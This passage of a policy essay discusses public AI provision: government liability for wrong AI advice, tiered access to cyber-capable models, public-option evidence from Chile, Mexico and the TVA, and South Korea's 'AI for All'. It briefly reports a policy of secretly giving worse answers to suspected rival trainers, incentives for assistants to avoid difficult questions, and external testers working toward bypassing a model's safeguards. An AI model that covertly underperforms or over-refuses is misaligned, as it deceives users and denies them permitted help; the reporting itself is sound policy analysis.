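A citizen who relies on a government may have less protection than one who relies on a company. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder followed a federal employee's outdated advice about how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't recover the money, because an official's mistake can't entitle anyone to a payment that Congress has not authorised. The statute that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence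 also excludes claims based on misrepresentation. These rules would probably apply to wrong advice from America.gov, which ended one answer about presidential term limits with a warning that it was not legal advice.

Suing the supplier instead would be difficult. The citizen has no contract with Google, and may be unable to show whether the mistake came from its model, the government's instructions or an outdated official website. If the government uses several suppliers, she may not know which company's model produced the answer. If she runs her own copy of an open-weight model, she may have nobody to sue.

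A clearer rule would make the government liable to the citizen and then let it recover the money from its supplier. The government chose the supplier and wrote the contract, so it is better placed than the citizen to find out what went wrong. If people relied on an official answer that was wrong, the law could at least excuse them from penalties and missed deadlines. If the system took a wrong action, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, the law could require the agency to reverse the transaction before investigating.

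Liability can also restrict access to information. An agency that pays for every mistake has a reason to make its assistant avoid difficult questions, including questions about what the government's own policies will do. The law could reduce this effect by covering concrete losses from errors about a person's own entitlements, but not answers to general questions about politics and policy.

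## The objection that wide access spreads dangerous capabilities

A government that gives everyone the strongest AI also gives it to people who want to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. The government can compensate a citizen if a public assistant gives her wrong advice about her pension, but compensation is a poor remedy if the assistant helps someone break into a hospital's computers. Providing a weaker system avoids this danger but leaves the strongest one with the few people whose power the policy was meant to balance.

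The AI researchers Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power concentrated. They add that regulators would probably not allow strong open models, because nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public.

The risk therefore depends on how the government provides AI. A government that runs the service on its own machines can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix faulty filters quickly. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy of the model. Publishing the weights protects citizens against a state that wants to control their assistant, but it also makes misuse harder to stop.

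### What the companies held back in 2026

The leading AI companies faced the same dilemma in 2026 and responded by offering one version of their best models to the public and another to customers they had vetted.

On 9 June Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells users when this happens. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The programme began in April with about 50 partners, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic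 Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra as ["the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed"](OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

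OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The public version could do defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it judged higher risk, and warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

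For most purposes, the gap between the two versions is small. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The gap hardly affects someone who wants help with a contract or a tax form, but it is large for a biologist, because Anthropic redirected most requests about biology and chemistry.

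Price also limits access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists paying ChatGPT customers and software developers as next to receive Astra after the first organisations. A government could remove the price barrier by buying subscriptions for everyone, but the safety restrictions would still apply.

In cybersecurity the gap is large, and Anthropic has measured it. In October the company reorganised its vetted access into three tiers. It then gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the tiers and reports the results:

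| Level of access | Who can get it | Attempts completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Any customer | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 4 |
| Red Team | Government and company teams that test defences by simulating attacks; no individuals | 34 |
| Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | — |

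The low score for Defense Access is partly intended, since that tier covers investigating attacks and checking for flaws, not simulating whole operations. Still, the same model went from completing none of the attempts to completing two-thirds of them when only the permissions changed.

The vetted group may also get a better model. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of customers who test defences. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). If that is right, lifting the restrictions on the public model would no longer give the public the same capabilities as the vetted group.

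### Keeping the strongest systems in few hands

The case for accepting some concentration starts with the fact that nobody can recall a published model. If a model could help someone design a weapon against which no defence exists, some authority would have to limit who can use it and have enough power to enforce that limit as training became cheaper. Threats of retaliation can restrain a handful of governments, but they are much less likely to restrain every person in a large population. On this view, protecting democracy means widening political control over a few powerful systems, for example by giving the legislature a say in their use, instead of handing out copies.

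The objection is strongest for weapons that are cheap to make and hard to defend against. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. It also depends on the people in charge being trustworthy, and those who fear extreme concentration of power doubt that they are.

In *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak rejects the idea that only the government and a few laboratories should have advanced AI. Barak is a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, but the essay gives his own views. He acknowledges that there were real Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy period and that the National Security Agency faced real terrorists, but he argues that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He wants investment in safeguards, but also evidence about how large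 the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

Barak's examples are a good warning against exaggerated threats, but they don't show what to do when a threat is as large as the authorities claim. His demand for evidence is also hard to meet while the companies hold most of it. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that the people who know most about frontier models work for firms that could benefit from rules limiting their competitors. Outside testing helps a little. Anthropic reported that its external testers had found no general method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

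### Building defences first

Drago and Laine think society should prepare for wide access by building defences. *The Intelligence Curse* sets out three steps: avert catastrophes, spread AI widely, and strengthen democratic institutions. The first step includes checking orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Drago and Laine want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed.

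They expect these defences to protect liberty as well as lives, because preventing a catastrophe would remove governments' main reason to centralise the technology.

Project Glasswing was an early test of this approach. According to Help Net Security, partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or highly serious. Yet in announcing a broader security programme in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". After a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair and every organisation that uses the software has to install it, which may take a small water company months.

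If Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag is right, withholding a model gives defenders roughly half a year before something similar is free to download. Biological defences would take longer, since new air filters have to be installed in buildings and new vaccines have to be given to people.

Under the defence-first plan, a few organisations would therefore still hold the strongest systems for a time. Drago and Laine want to reduce the risks to an acceptable level but don't specify a test for when society has reached it. Without one, a company or government could keep saying the world isn't ready. A government could set a test in advance, for instance by promising to release a restricted function once most hospitals and utilities have installed the relevant repairs.

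### A research commons

Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes sharing the ability to work on advanced AI rather than sharing the finished product. He wants a "research commons" where scientists from many institutions would have state-of-the-art models and nearly as much computing power as the leading companies. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares it with the early internet, which grew because its designers let anyone build on it without asking the telephone companies for permission.

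Konwinski takes the risk of AI-assisted attacks seriously and argues that it calls for more researchers outside the companies. Aviation and medicine became safer because people could challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He concedes that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, but hopes that limited resources would push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

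Asawa and Gonzalez suggest that such an institution could handle dangerous knowledge by letting trusted researchers examine a company's model in a secure setting, without publishing the weights. They compare this to drug approval, in which regulators and outside scientists check a company's findings. They also want permanent funding from several sources, because they think the cost of research led earlier AI laboratories to set up for-profit businesses. The two proposals are not fully independent, since Asawa and Gonzalez thank Konwinski for comments on their essay.

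A commons could train the engineers that a regulator or a public AI service needs. But it would serve researchers, so most citizens would gain only indirectly. It would also need rules about whom to admit, the same problem the companies face with their tiers.

### Who decides the tiers

Tiered access gives users different levels of a model's capability, according to risk and vetting. The companies have chosen this compromise, and at present they mostly decide who belongs in which tier. OpenAI says it relies on objective criteria and identity checks so that legitimate users of all sizes can qualify, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). By April 2026, OpenAI was extending its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)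 described the result as a new centre of power, because a security firm's success now depends partly on whether an AI company gives it access.

A company can also use restrictions to protect its business. Fable 5 passes requests that look like part of an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a competing system to the older model. Anthropic gives a safety reason, that someone could release the copy without safeguards, but the rule also hinders competitors. Konwinski says that Anthropic had a policy that let it secretly give worse answers to users who appeared to be training rival models, and that it backed down after researchers objected.

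The US government is increasingly involved in these decisions. Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier together with the government. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

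Anthropic later restored both models, but if another country had bought Fable 5 for its whole population, an American order would have cut everyone off in one evening. A government can guarantee access only to a model that it can keep running itself or through a supplier under its own laws.

Companies can sometimes act as a check on the state. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models. But governments are among the first to receive the strongest tools. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the American cyber-defence agency got an earlier Mythos model before the White House had set clear rules for using it.

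An independent licensing body would be a better judge than a company or a minister. It could publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals to a court. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The body would still depend on the companies for much of its technical information unless it could test the models.

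### Whether a counterweight survives

Most citizens might not need the most powerful tools if journalists, auditors and opposition groups had them. People already rely on newspapers and auditors to examine documents they will never read themselves. Hadshar's proposal to give top systems to several trusted bodies is based on the same idea.

The tiers of 2026 serve a different purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's list of the groups OpenAI promised to admit includes governments, cloud companies, banks, hospitals and water utilities, but no journalists, civic groups or opposition parties. The tiers also unlock the wrong functions for most of this work, such as help simulating cyberattacks. A newspaper that suspects an assistant of favouring its maker needs to run thousands of test questions and, ideally, have an expert examine the model's weights and instructions.

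Monitoring is another obstacle. AI companies keep records of what vetted users do to detect misuse, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. It promises to use the records only for safety and to log each time an employee views them. A journalist investigating Anthropic would still leave her questions on its servers. In the autumn OpenAI told members of one of its cyber programmes that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. After complaints it said it would use the data only to prevent abuse, Johnson reports. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store such data in cloud systems they control, which might also protect a newspaper if it qualified.

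Opposition groups are in a harder position because the government may help decide whether they qualify. A ruling party has little reason to approve a powerful tool for its opponents, and could call a refusal a security decision. The law would need to give these groups a right to apply to someone other than the government, and bar officials from withdrawing access without a court's approval.

With these protections, tiered access could preserve much of the public's ability to expose abuses, but it would do less for people's economic power. A start-up, for example, can't build a competing product on a model it is only allowed to inspect. A safety rule should therefore restrict only dangerous functions.

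## Whether public provision disciplines private firms

If the market-power argument is right, a public AI service would push private companies to cut their prices or improve their products. National AI services are too new to test this. But governments have competed with private sellers of medicines, milk and electricity, and economists have measured how those sellers responded. The sellers cut their prices in some of these markets and raised them in at least one.

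### Public pharmacies in Chile

Chile's three largest pharmacy chains have about 80% of the market, and a price-fixing scandal in 2008 involved all three. In October 2015 a left-wing mayor responded to public anger by opening the country's first public pharmacy. The mayor's popularity rose sharply, other mayors copied the idea, and by the end of 2018, 146 of Chile's 344 counties had public pharmacies.

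The public pharmacies sold the same drugs for about a third of the private price, partly because a state purchasing body bargained with manufacturers on behalf of public hospitals and clinics as well as the pharmacies. But their service was worse. Each county had only one public pharmacy, and the average resident had 20 private ones closer to home. The public pharmacies also had shorter opening hours and longer queues. For each active ingredient they stocked, they carried about two products, compared with 15 at private pharmacies.

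Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2023), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, measured how private pharmacies reacted to public ones, using monthly prices and sales for 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018. Because the public pharmacies opened at different times, they could compare markets that had just gained one with markets that hadn't. Counties that opened a public pharmacy were richer and more densely populated than those that never did, which would distort a simple comparison. But among the counties that opened one, the timing had little to do with the local drug market and depended partly on delays in issuing health permits. Private prices and sales also showed no unusual trend before the openings.

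Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, nearby private pharmacies were selling about 4% less and charging about 1% more. Their prices rose more where the public pharmacy had a poorer range of products.

Losing customers gives a company a reason to cut its prices, but it also changes who the remaining customers are. In Chile, the people who cared most about price switched to public pharmacies. Those who stayed with private pharmacies cared more about convenience, so the pharmacies could charge them more. This effect was slightly stronger than the pressure to cut prices, so private pharmacies' prices rose slightly.

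People who switched to public pharmacies saved about $144 a year, while those who stayed with private ones paid about $2 more. Since few people switched, the average saving was only $3.50. Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would cut the country's spending on drugs by 1.6%, and that this saving would exceed the cost of the policy by 8.7%. The estimate accounts for the higher private prices, but not for the time people spend travelling and queueing. The public pharmacies were probably worthwhile for the people who used them, but they did not discipline the private chains.

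A 1% increase is small, and Chile may be unusual. Atal and colleagues note that most earlier studies of public competition found that private prices fell.

### How a free competitor can raise prices

Suppose an AI company spends $2 a month on serving each user. It has 60 casual users, who would pay up to $10, and 40 heavy users, who would pay up to $20, and it charges everyone the same price. The company charges $10, because everyone subscribes at that price and it earns $8 from each of 100 people, or $800. At $20, only the heavy users would subscribe, and it would earn $18 from each of 40 people, or $720.

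The government then offers a free AI system. Casual users value it at 6, and because they can get that for free, they will pay the company at most 4. Heavy users value it at only 1, because it can't do most of their work, so they will still pay the company up to 19. The company can charge 4, keep everyone and earn 200, or charge 19, keep only the heavy users and earn 680. It therefore raises its price to 19, almost double the old one.

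Each casual user gains 6, for a total of 360, and each heavy user loses 9, also 360 in total. Users as a group gain nothing, the company loses 120 in profit, and taxpayers pay for the public system.

If heavy users instead value the public system at 15, they will pay the company no more than 5. It would then earn only 120 by serving them alone, so it does better by charging 4 and keeping everyone. The table shows how the company's decision changes with the value heavy users place on the public system, while casual users value it at 6 throughout.

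| Value of the public system to a heavy user | Most a heavy user will pay the company | Profit from heavy users alone | Profit from charging everyone 4 | Price the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 680 | 200 | 19 |
| 8 | 12 | 400 | 200 | 12 |
| 11 | 9 | 280 | 200 | 9 |
| 15 | 5 | 120 | 200 | 4 |

The private price rises above its original level if heavy users value the public system at less than 10, and falls to 4 if they value it at more than 13. Between those values, the company gives up its casual users but charges heavy users less than before. To lower the private price, the public system therefore has to be good enough for the company's most valuable customers, not only for those who would have paid least.

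Atal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own model of the pharmacy market. Private pharmacies are more likely to raise prices when the people who value them most also value the public pharmacy least, and when customers differ widely in what they will pay.

Difficulty in switching has the same effect as poor quality. If heavy users think the public system is worth 15, but value the trouble of moving their files and software to it at 10, they will treat it as worth 5. The company can then charge them 15 and ignore everyone else. This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's case for combining a public option with rules that make it easier to leave a supplier.

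### Subsidised milk in Mexico

Mexico's government sells fortified milk through a state company, Liconsa, at about a third of the average price of private brands. Buyers need a ration card, but more than 90% of households include someone who is eligible. Buyers may have to queue before seven in the morning, and in a blind tasting, people liked the milk less than private brands. Even so, Liconsa had 13% of urban milk sales by value, and 15% of well-off households bought some in January 2010.

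The private milk market is concentrated, with two companies making 58% of sales. *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (Jiménez-Hernández and Seira, 2022) studies what happened when the government opened hundreds of new milk shops in 2013 and 2014 as part of a campaign against hunger. It uses the shopping records of several thousand households to compare small areas before and after a shop opened.

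A year after an opening, households in the area were 10 percentage points more likely to buy government milk. After two years, they were paying 2.3% less per litre for private brands. The openings had no effect on the prices of soft drinks, yogurt or cereal, so a general fall in local prices is an unlikely explanation.

Government milk lowered prices most for the private brands that most resembled it. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira found that households 5.8 kilometres closer to a government shop paid about 5% less for private milk similar to that of Liconsa, the government supplier, in features such as fat content and packaging. For other private milk the difference was about 1%, which could be due to chance. A public AI that matches private services at only some tasks would probably also lower private prices more for those tasks than for others.

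Some of the apparent fall in prices may come from people choosing cheaper kinds of milk. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira found that living closer to a shop made only about a quarter as much difference to the price when they compared purchases of the same kind of private milk. The 2.3% figure is an average across everything people bought, so it may overstate how much companies cut the price of a particular carton.

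Some evidence also suggests that private companies used the government's price as a reference. In August 2013 the government raised the price of its milk by 33 centavos a litre, adjusted for inflation, and private prices rose by 34 centavos at almost the same time. Higher costs probably don't explain the private increase, because the government had started paying farmers more two months earlier, and the largest private producers, which control their own supply, also raised their prices. But the government's change was nationwide, so there was no unaffected region for comparison. If private companies did follow the government's price, a public price can raise private prices as well as lower them, and a government that raises the fee for its AI service to save money might make private services more expensive too.

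Jiménez-Hernández and Seira then used a market model to estimate what would happen if the government spent the same money on vouchers for private milk. Companies would raise their prices and capture about 26% of the subsidy. Vouchers limited to certain brands would raise prices even more. The same could happen if governments buy AI subscriptions for their citizens, especially from one company. However, a government that buys in bulk can negotiate a discount, which the model's milk vouchers don't allow for.

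The Chilean and Mexican governments both offered a cheap product with worse service, but private prices moved in opposite directions. This is most likely because more of the private sellers' customers in Mexico saw the public product as an acceptable substitute. Mexico's Liconsa had about three times the market share of Chile's public pharmacies, and some of its customers came from richer households.

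Neither study found that private sellers offered a wider range of products in response. Range is only one part of quality, but this is a reason to doubt that a public supplier will force private ones to improve. The milk study also found no sign that private suppliers left the market, which is weak evidence against crowding out. But Mexico has had a government milk programme since about 1944, so any companies that couldn't compete with it may have closed long before the study began.

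### American electricity in the 1930s

In his 1932 presidential campaign, Franklin Roosevelt claimed that private electricity companies were overcharging customers. The next year Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body that built dams and sold the electricity they generated. Roosevelt wanted its prices to be a "yardstick" for private companies' prices. *Yardstick Competition*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, calls the TVA the most important test of this idea.

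The TVA charged about 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour when the national average was 5.5, according to *The History of Economic Thought Surrounding the Public Utility Holding Company Act* (Reavis, 2007), a student paper that summarises research by the economic historian William Emmons. The magazine *Financial History* (2022) reports that private companies near the TVA cut their rates by an average of 30% and still made respectable profits, which suggests they had been charging well above their costs.

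The 30% cut is much larger than any effect in Chile or Mexico, but the evidence for it is weaker because it doesn't account for how prices would have changed without the TVA. Roosevelt's government was also breaking up the holding companies that controlled most private electricity supply. Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, assessed the reforms statistically and concluded that adding competition had produced better results than the traditional approach of regulating electricity companies as natural monopolies.

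Sometimes the threat of public competition was enough to lower private electricity prices. The federal government offered cheap loans to towns that wanted to build their own power plants, and according to Reavis, some private companies lowered their rates as soon as a town applied. In *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, Kitchens and Jaworski (2016) studied more than 15,000 American markets and found that public electricity was only slightly cheaper than private electricity in 1935, and that the difference was negligible by 1940. They think private companies kept their prices down because towns could replace them with public suppliers.

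Similar prices could also mean that public suppliers had no cost advantage to pass on, so they don't prove this. But if Kitchens and Jaworski are right, a simple comparison of public and private prices understates what public provision achieves. The same happens in the last row of the worked example, where the company matches the public system so closely that nobody needs to switch. A town in the 1930s could threaten to build a power plant because the technology was familiar and loans were available. To make a similar threat to an AI company, a government would need engineers and computing capacity it could put to use quickly.

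Regulators can also use a public price as a yardstick. Reavis describes one attempt in Crisp County, Georgia, where a new public supplier undercut the private Georgia Power Company and then announced that it was halving its rates. The state regulator ordered Georgia Power to explain why it should not make the same cut statewide. The company went to court and blocked the new rates. A public body that published the cost of running an AI service would similarly have little effect on private prices if regulators had no legal power to act on the comparison.

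A fair comparison is also hard to define. A TVA dam controlled floods and helped ships as well as producing electricity, so someone had to decide how much of its cost to include in the electricity price. Financial History calls the yardstick a "controversial and unworkable notion". A government that runs a chatbot on a supercomputer it also uses for weather forecasting would have the same problem.

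The competition in Tennessee didn't last. In 1939 the TVA and a group of local public bodies bought the Tennessee Electric Power Company, a private competitor that had fought the TVA in court, for $78.4 million. The company's customers were left with no alternative to the public supplier, though they may still have been better off. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) calls the TVA's present record mixed but finds that it supplies cheaper and cleaner electricity than investor-owned companies do. A public supplier can therefore serve its own customers well without disciplining private firms, particularly if it becomes the only supplier.

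### How AI differs from these markets

Atal and colleagues expect public competitors to work best where private companies have a lot of market power and the government can buy its supplies more cheaply than they can. The AI industry may meet the first condition, at least for cloud computing, but it probably doesn't meet the second. Chile's government could bargain for low drug prices because its hospitals were important customers, but a government would be a small buyer of AI chips next to Microsoft or Google.

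AI companies already give away basic versions of their assistants, so a public service can't undercut them on price. It could still offer stronger privacy, higher usage limits or a promise not to show advertisements, and private companies might have to respond. None of the studies of medicines, milk and electricity measured that kind of competition.

Companies also charge different prices for different versions, which changes the worked example. Suppose the company can sell a basic version to casual users and a full version to heavy users, who need the extra features. Without a public system, it charges 10 and 20. If the government offers the public system, which heavy users value at only 1, the company cuts the basic price to 4 but the full price only to 19. Nobody pays more than before, which is better than the single-price outcome. But heavy users gain almost nothing, and if the basic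 version was already free, the public system barely affects prices.

Medicines and milk change slowly, but an AI model can look outdated within months. In the single-price example, heavy users value the public system at 15 and the company charges 4. Suppose the company improves its product, so that heavy users value it at 30 instead of 20. They will now pay up to 15 for it, the difference between 30 and the 15 they still get from the public system. The company raises its price from 4 to 15 and drops its casual users, even though the public system is no worse. The public system still has some effect, since without it the company could charge heavy users 30. But to keep the price at 4, the government would have to improve its system about as fast as the company improves its product. Running the latest open-weight models would be the easiest way to try.

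The largest AI companies sell to most of the world. Mexico's milk producers have to care about losing Mexican customers, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might not change its prices worldwide when one small country launches a free assistant. It could offer a discount in that country alone or accept the loss. Several countries that shared a public service would have more influence.

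If the global price war between private developers has already brought the price of simple AI tasks close to cost, a public competitor can't push it much lower. Cloud computing is a more promising target because its margins are high. But the valuable customers there are businesses, which would have to trust a public cloud with their own products before it could restrain private prices.

Even a large fall in prices might not reduce the companies' other powers. In the worked example, the company that cuts its price to 4 keeps all 100 of its users, and it still decides what the assistant tells them and holds the records of what they ask. When it raises its price to 19 instead, 60 people leave for the public system and escape that control. So the more a public system lowers private prices, the fewer people may need to switch to it.

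People who fear extreme concentration of power care even less about subscription prices, because they worry about companies that no longer need ordinary customers.

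## Whether a government can supply a good enough system, and at what cost

A public AI has to satisfy the customers who pay most if it is to push private prices down. Even to widen access, it has to improve on the assistants that companies already give away. South Korea is making the largest attempt so far. Its government plans to open "AI for All" to about 52 million people on 15 December 2026, and has published enough about the rules, budget and targets for outsiders to estimate what the service could do. South Korea has its own AI developers and chip designers, so most other countries would find the same plan harder.

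### What South Korea is building

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the programme in July and said that everyone should learn to use AI as they learn the alphabet and arithmetic, without worrying about the cost. According to Jeong (2026), in *Free domestic AI chatbot to arrive within the year*, the programme aims to narrow the gap between people who use AI and people who don't, and eventually to give every citizen an agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

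President Lee Jae Myung puts more weight on security. CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* reports that he wants Koreans to manage their own data. Segye Ilbo's *The more you use Korean AI, the more you benefit* reports that he also fears foreign companies could capture the market and then stop supplying it, which would affect public administration and defence. A foreign service can disappear suddenly, as happened in June when an American order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5.

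The programme is therefore meant to reduce dependence on foreign companies, not the power of large companies in general. OhmyNews reports that on 28 August the ministry chose three consortia to build the service. SK Telecom and KT, two of the country's main telephone companies, lead one each, and Kakao, which runs the country's most popular messaging app, leads the third. Each consortium will offer a separate service on its own platform under a shared brand. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the programme runs until 2030.

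Ahn (2026), in *'AI for All' to start beta in September and full service in December*, sets out the main rules of the tender:

- **Free basics.** Each consortium must offer a general chatbot and an agent for public services. Their essential functions should be free, with no limit on use. Companies may charge for specialised or advanced functions, or show advertisements in them.
- **Domestic models.** Korean models must do at least 50% of the work, and models from other Korean companies at least 30%. The consortia may use foreign models only for tasks that Korean ones handle badly, such as difficult reasoning.
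- **Responsibility.** The company that runs a service stores its users' data and answers for leaks and errors, while the government monitors how it uses the data.

Officials were considering measuring the 50% share by output tokens, the units of text that a model writes. Compliance would be easy to check, but a consortium could easily meet the rule without much benefit to Korean developers. It could give long, simple jobs to a Korean model and send the most valuable work, the short but difficult questions, to foreign models.

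The 30% rule should help smaller developers, because a large company can't rely only on its own model. KT's consortium includes several. The consortium's software will judge the type and difficulty of each question and pass it to a suitable model (Shim 2026). The start-up Upstage supplies models for conversation and complex requests, Motif handles very long documents, and NC AI generates speech and 3D images. Someone who asks about rent support for young people would get one answer about who qualifies and how to apply, without needing to know which model wrote it. Another member, Rebellions, supplies Korean-designed AI chips.

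The link to government services is the main feature that foreign assistants can't easily copy. Ministries plan to introduce 31 AI services in 2026 and 15 more in 2027, including tax advice and help with health. They plan to connect these to AI for All in stages. SK Telecom also wants to let people use its assistant by phone or text message, which would help those who find apps difficult.

The government's announcement, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (2026), says the science ministry will run AI for All. In practice, companies run it, while the ministry pays and sets the rules. Under Sitaraman and Parek's narrow definition, this is outsourcing rather than a public option. However, the ministry can threaten to replace a company that attracts few users.

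### How good it is likely to be

On 2 December, the three services were still in final review before opening, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The evidence about their quality therefore comes from officials and from tests of Korean models.

Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the service had reached about 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. According to Pressian, he said the ministry had originally aimed to match the free versions of those services, but raised the target because an equivalent service would give people no reason to switch. He conceded that it would be a lie to claim Korean AI had caught up in reasoning, and said the service might not reach its complete form until the end of 2027. The prime minister, Han Seong-sook, who used to work at the internet company Naver, said half-jokingly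 that people launching a service tend to raise expectations too high.

A percentage of "performance" means little without a named test, and accounts of the meeting mention none. The best independent evidence comes from researchers at Seoul National University, who gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean. Seo (2026), in *GPT and Claude win on points*, reports the best result on each side:

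| Area | Best foreign model | Score | Best Korean model | Score | Korean score as a share of foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.12 | Kakao Kanana 2 | 95.41 | 96% |
| Advanced science | GPT-5.5 | 97.77 | Kakao Kanana 2 | 88.52 | 91% |
| Following instructions | Gemma 4 | 85.02 | Kakao Kanana 2 | 76.58 | 90% |
| Understanding literature | Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.76 | KT Mi:dm 2.0 | 86.65 | 88% |
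| Mathematical reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 96.29 | SK Telecom A.X 4.0 Light | 82.18 | 85% |
| Understanding emotions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.23 | LG Exaone 4.0 | 61.06 | 77% |
| Common sense and context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.37 | LG Exaone 4.0 | 69.77 | 75% |

The Korean score is at least 90% of the foreign one in three of the seven areas, and the average is about 86%. That average uses the best Korean model in each area, and no single model does that well in all seven, so the result is less close to Bae's claim than it first appears. Software that sends each question to the best model for its area could come close to these scores, if it always classified the question correctly.

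Comparing scores can also understate the gap a user would notice. In advanced science, the best Korean model reaches 91% of the foreign score but gets more than 11% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5.5 gets about 2% wrong. A student who relied on the Korean model would see about five times as many mistakes. Mistakes also accumulate when an agent completes many steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task without an error only about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time.

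The university's results are weaker evidence about AI for All than about Korean models in general. The university did not test Upstage's models, which KT's service will use for most conversations, and the consortia may use newer versions of the models it did test. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then. A chatbot that can search current Korean information may give better everyday answers than its underlying model would alone.

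Google's open-weight Gemma 4 followed instructions better than any Korean model in the test, and better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A government that only wanted the best free assistant could run such models on its own machines, where Google couldn't read people's questions or switch the service off. By requiring Korean models under the 50% rule, South Korea accepts somewhat lower quality in exchange for developers who can keep producing new models at home. The requirement may be worthwhile as insurance, but it isn't necessary for universal access.

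In August, 200 citizens judged several state-supported models in a competition to choose national models. *Trying out the national AI* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that they welcomed the chance to try them, but that safety and the lack of a reason to use the models remained problems. A Kakao vice-president acknowledged that Korean products could hardly beat American ones on performance alone for now, and said his company would concentrate on convenience.

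### What the money buys

In 2026 the government is lending the consortia up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. An official explained that this should be enough because the companies are building a service from existing models, which takes far less computing than training new ones. Answering millions of people will take more. Ahn (2026), in *Will 'AI for All' become one service?*, gives the plan for 2027, which totals 250 billion won:

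- about 170 billion won to rent some 2,000 B200 chips;
- 30 billion won in direct support, shared equally among the three consortia;
- 50 billion won to expand the range of agents.

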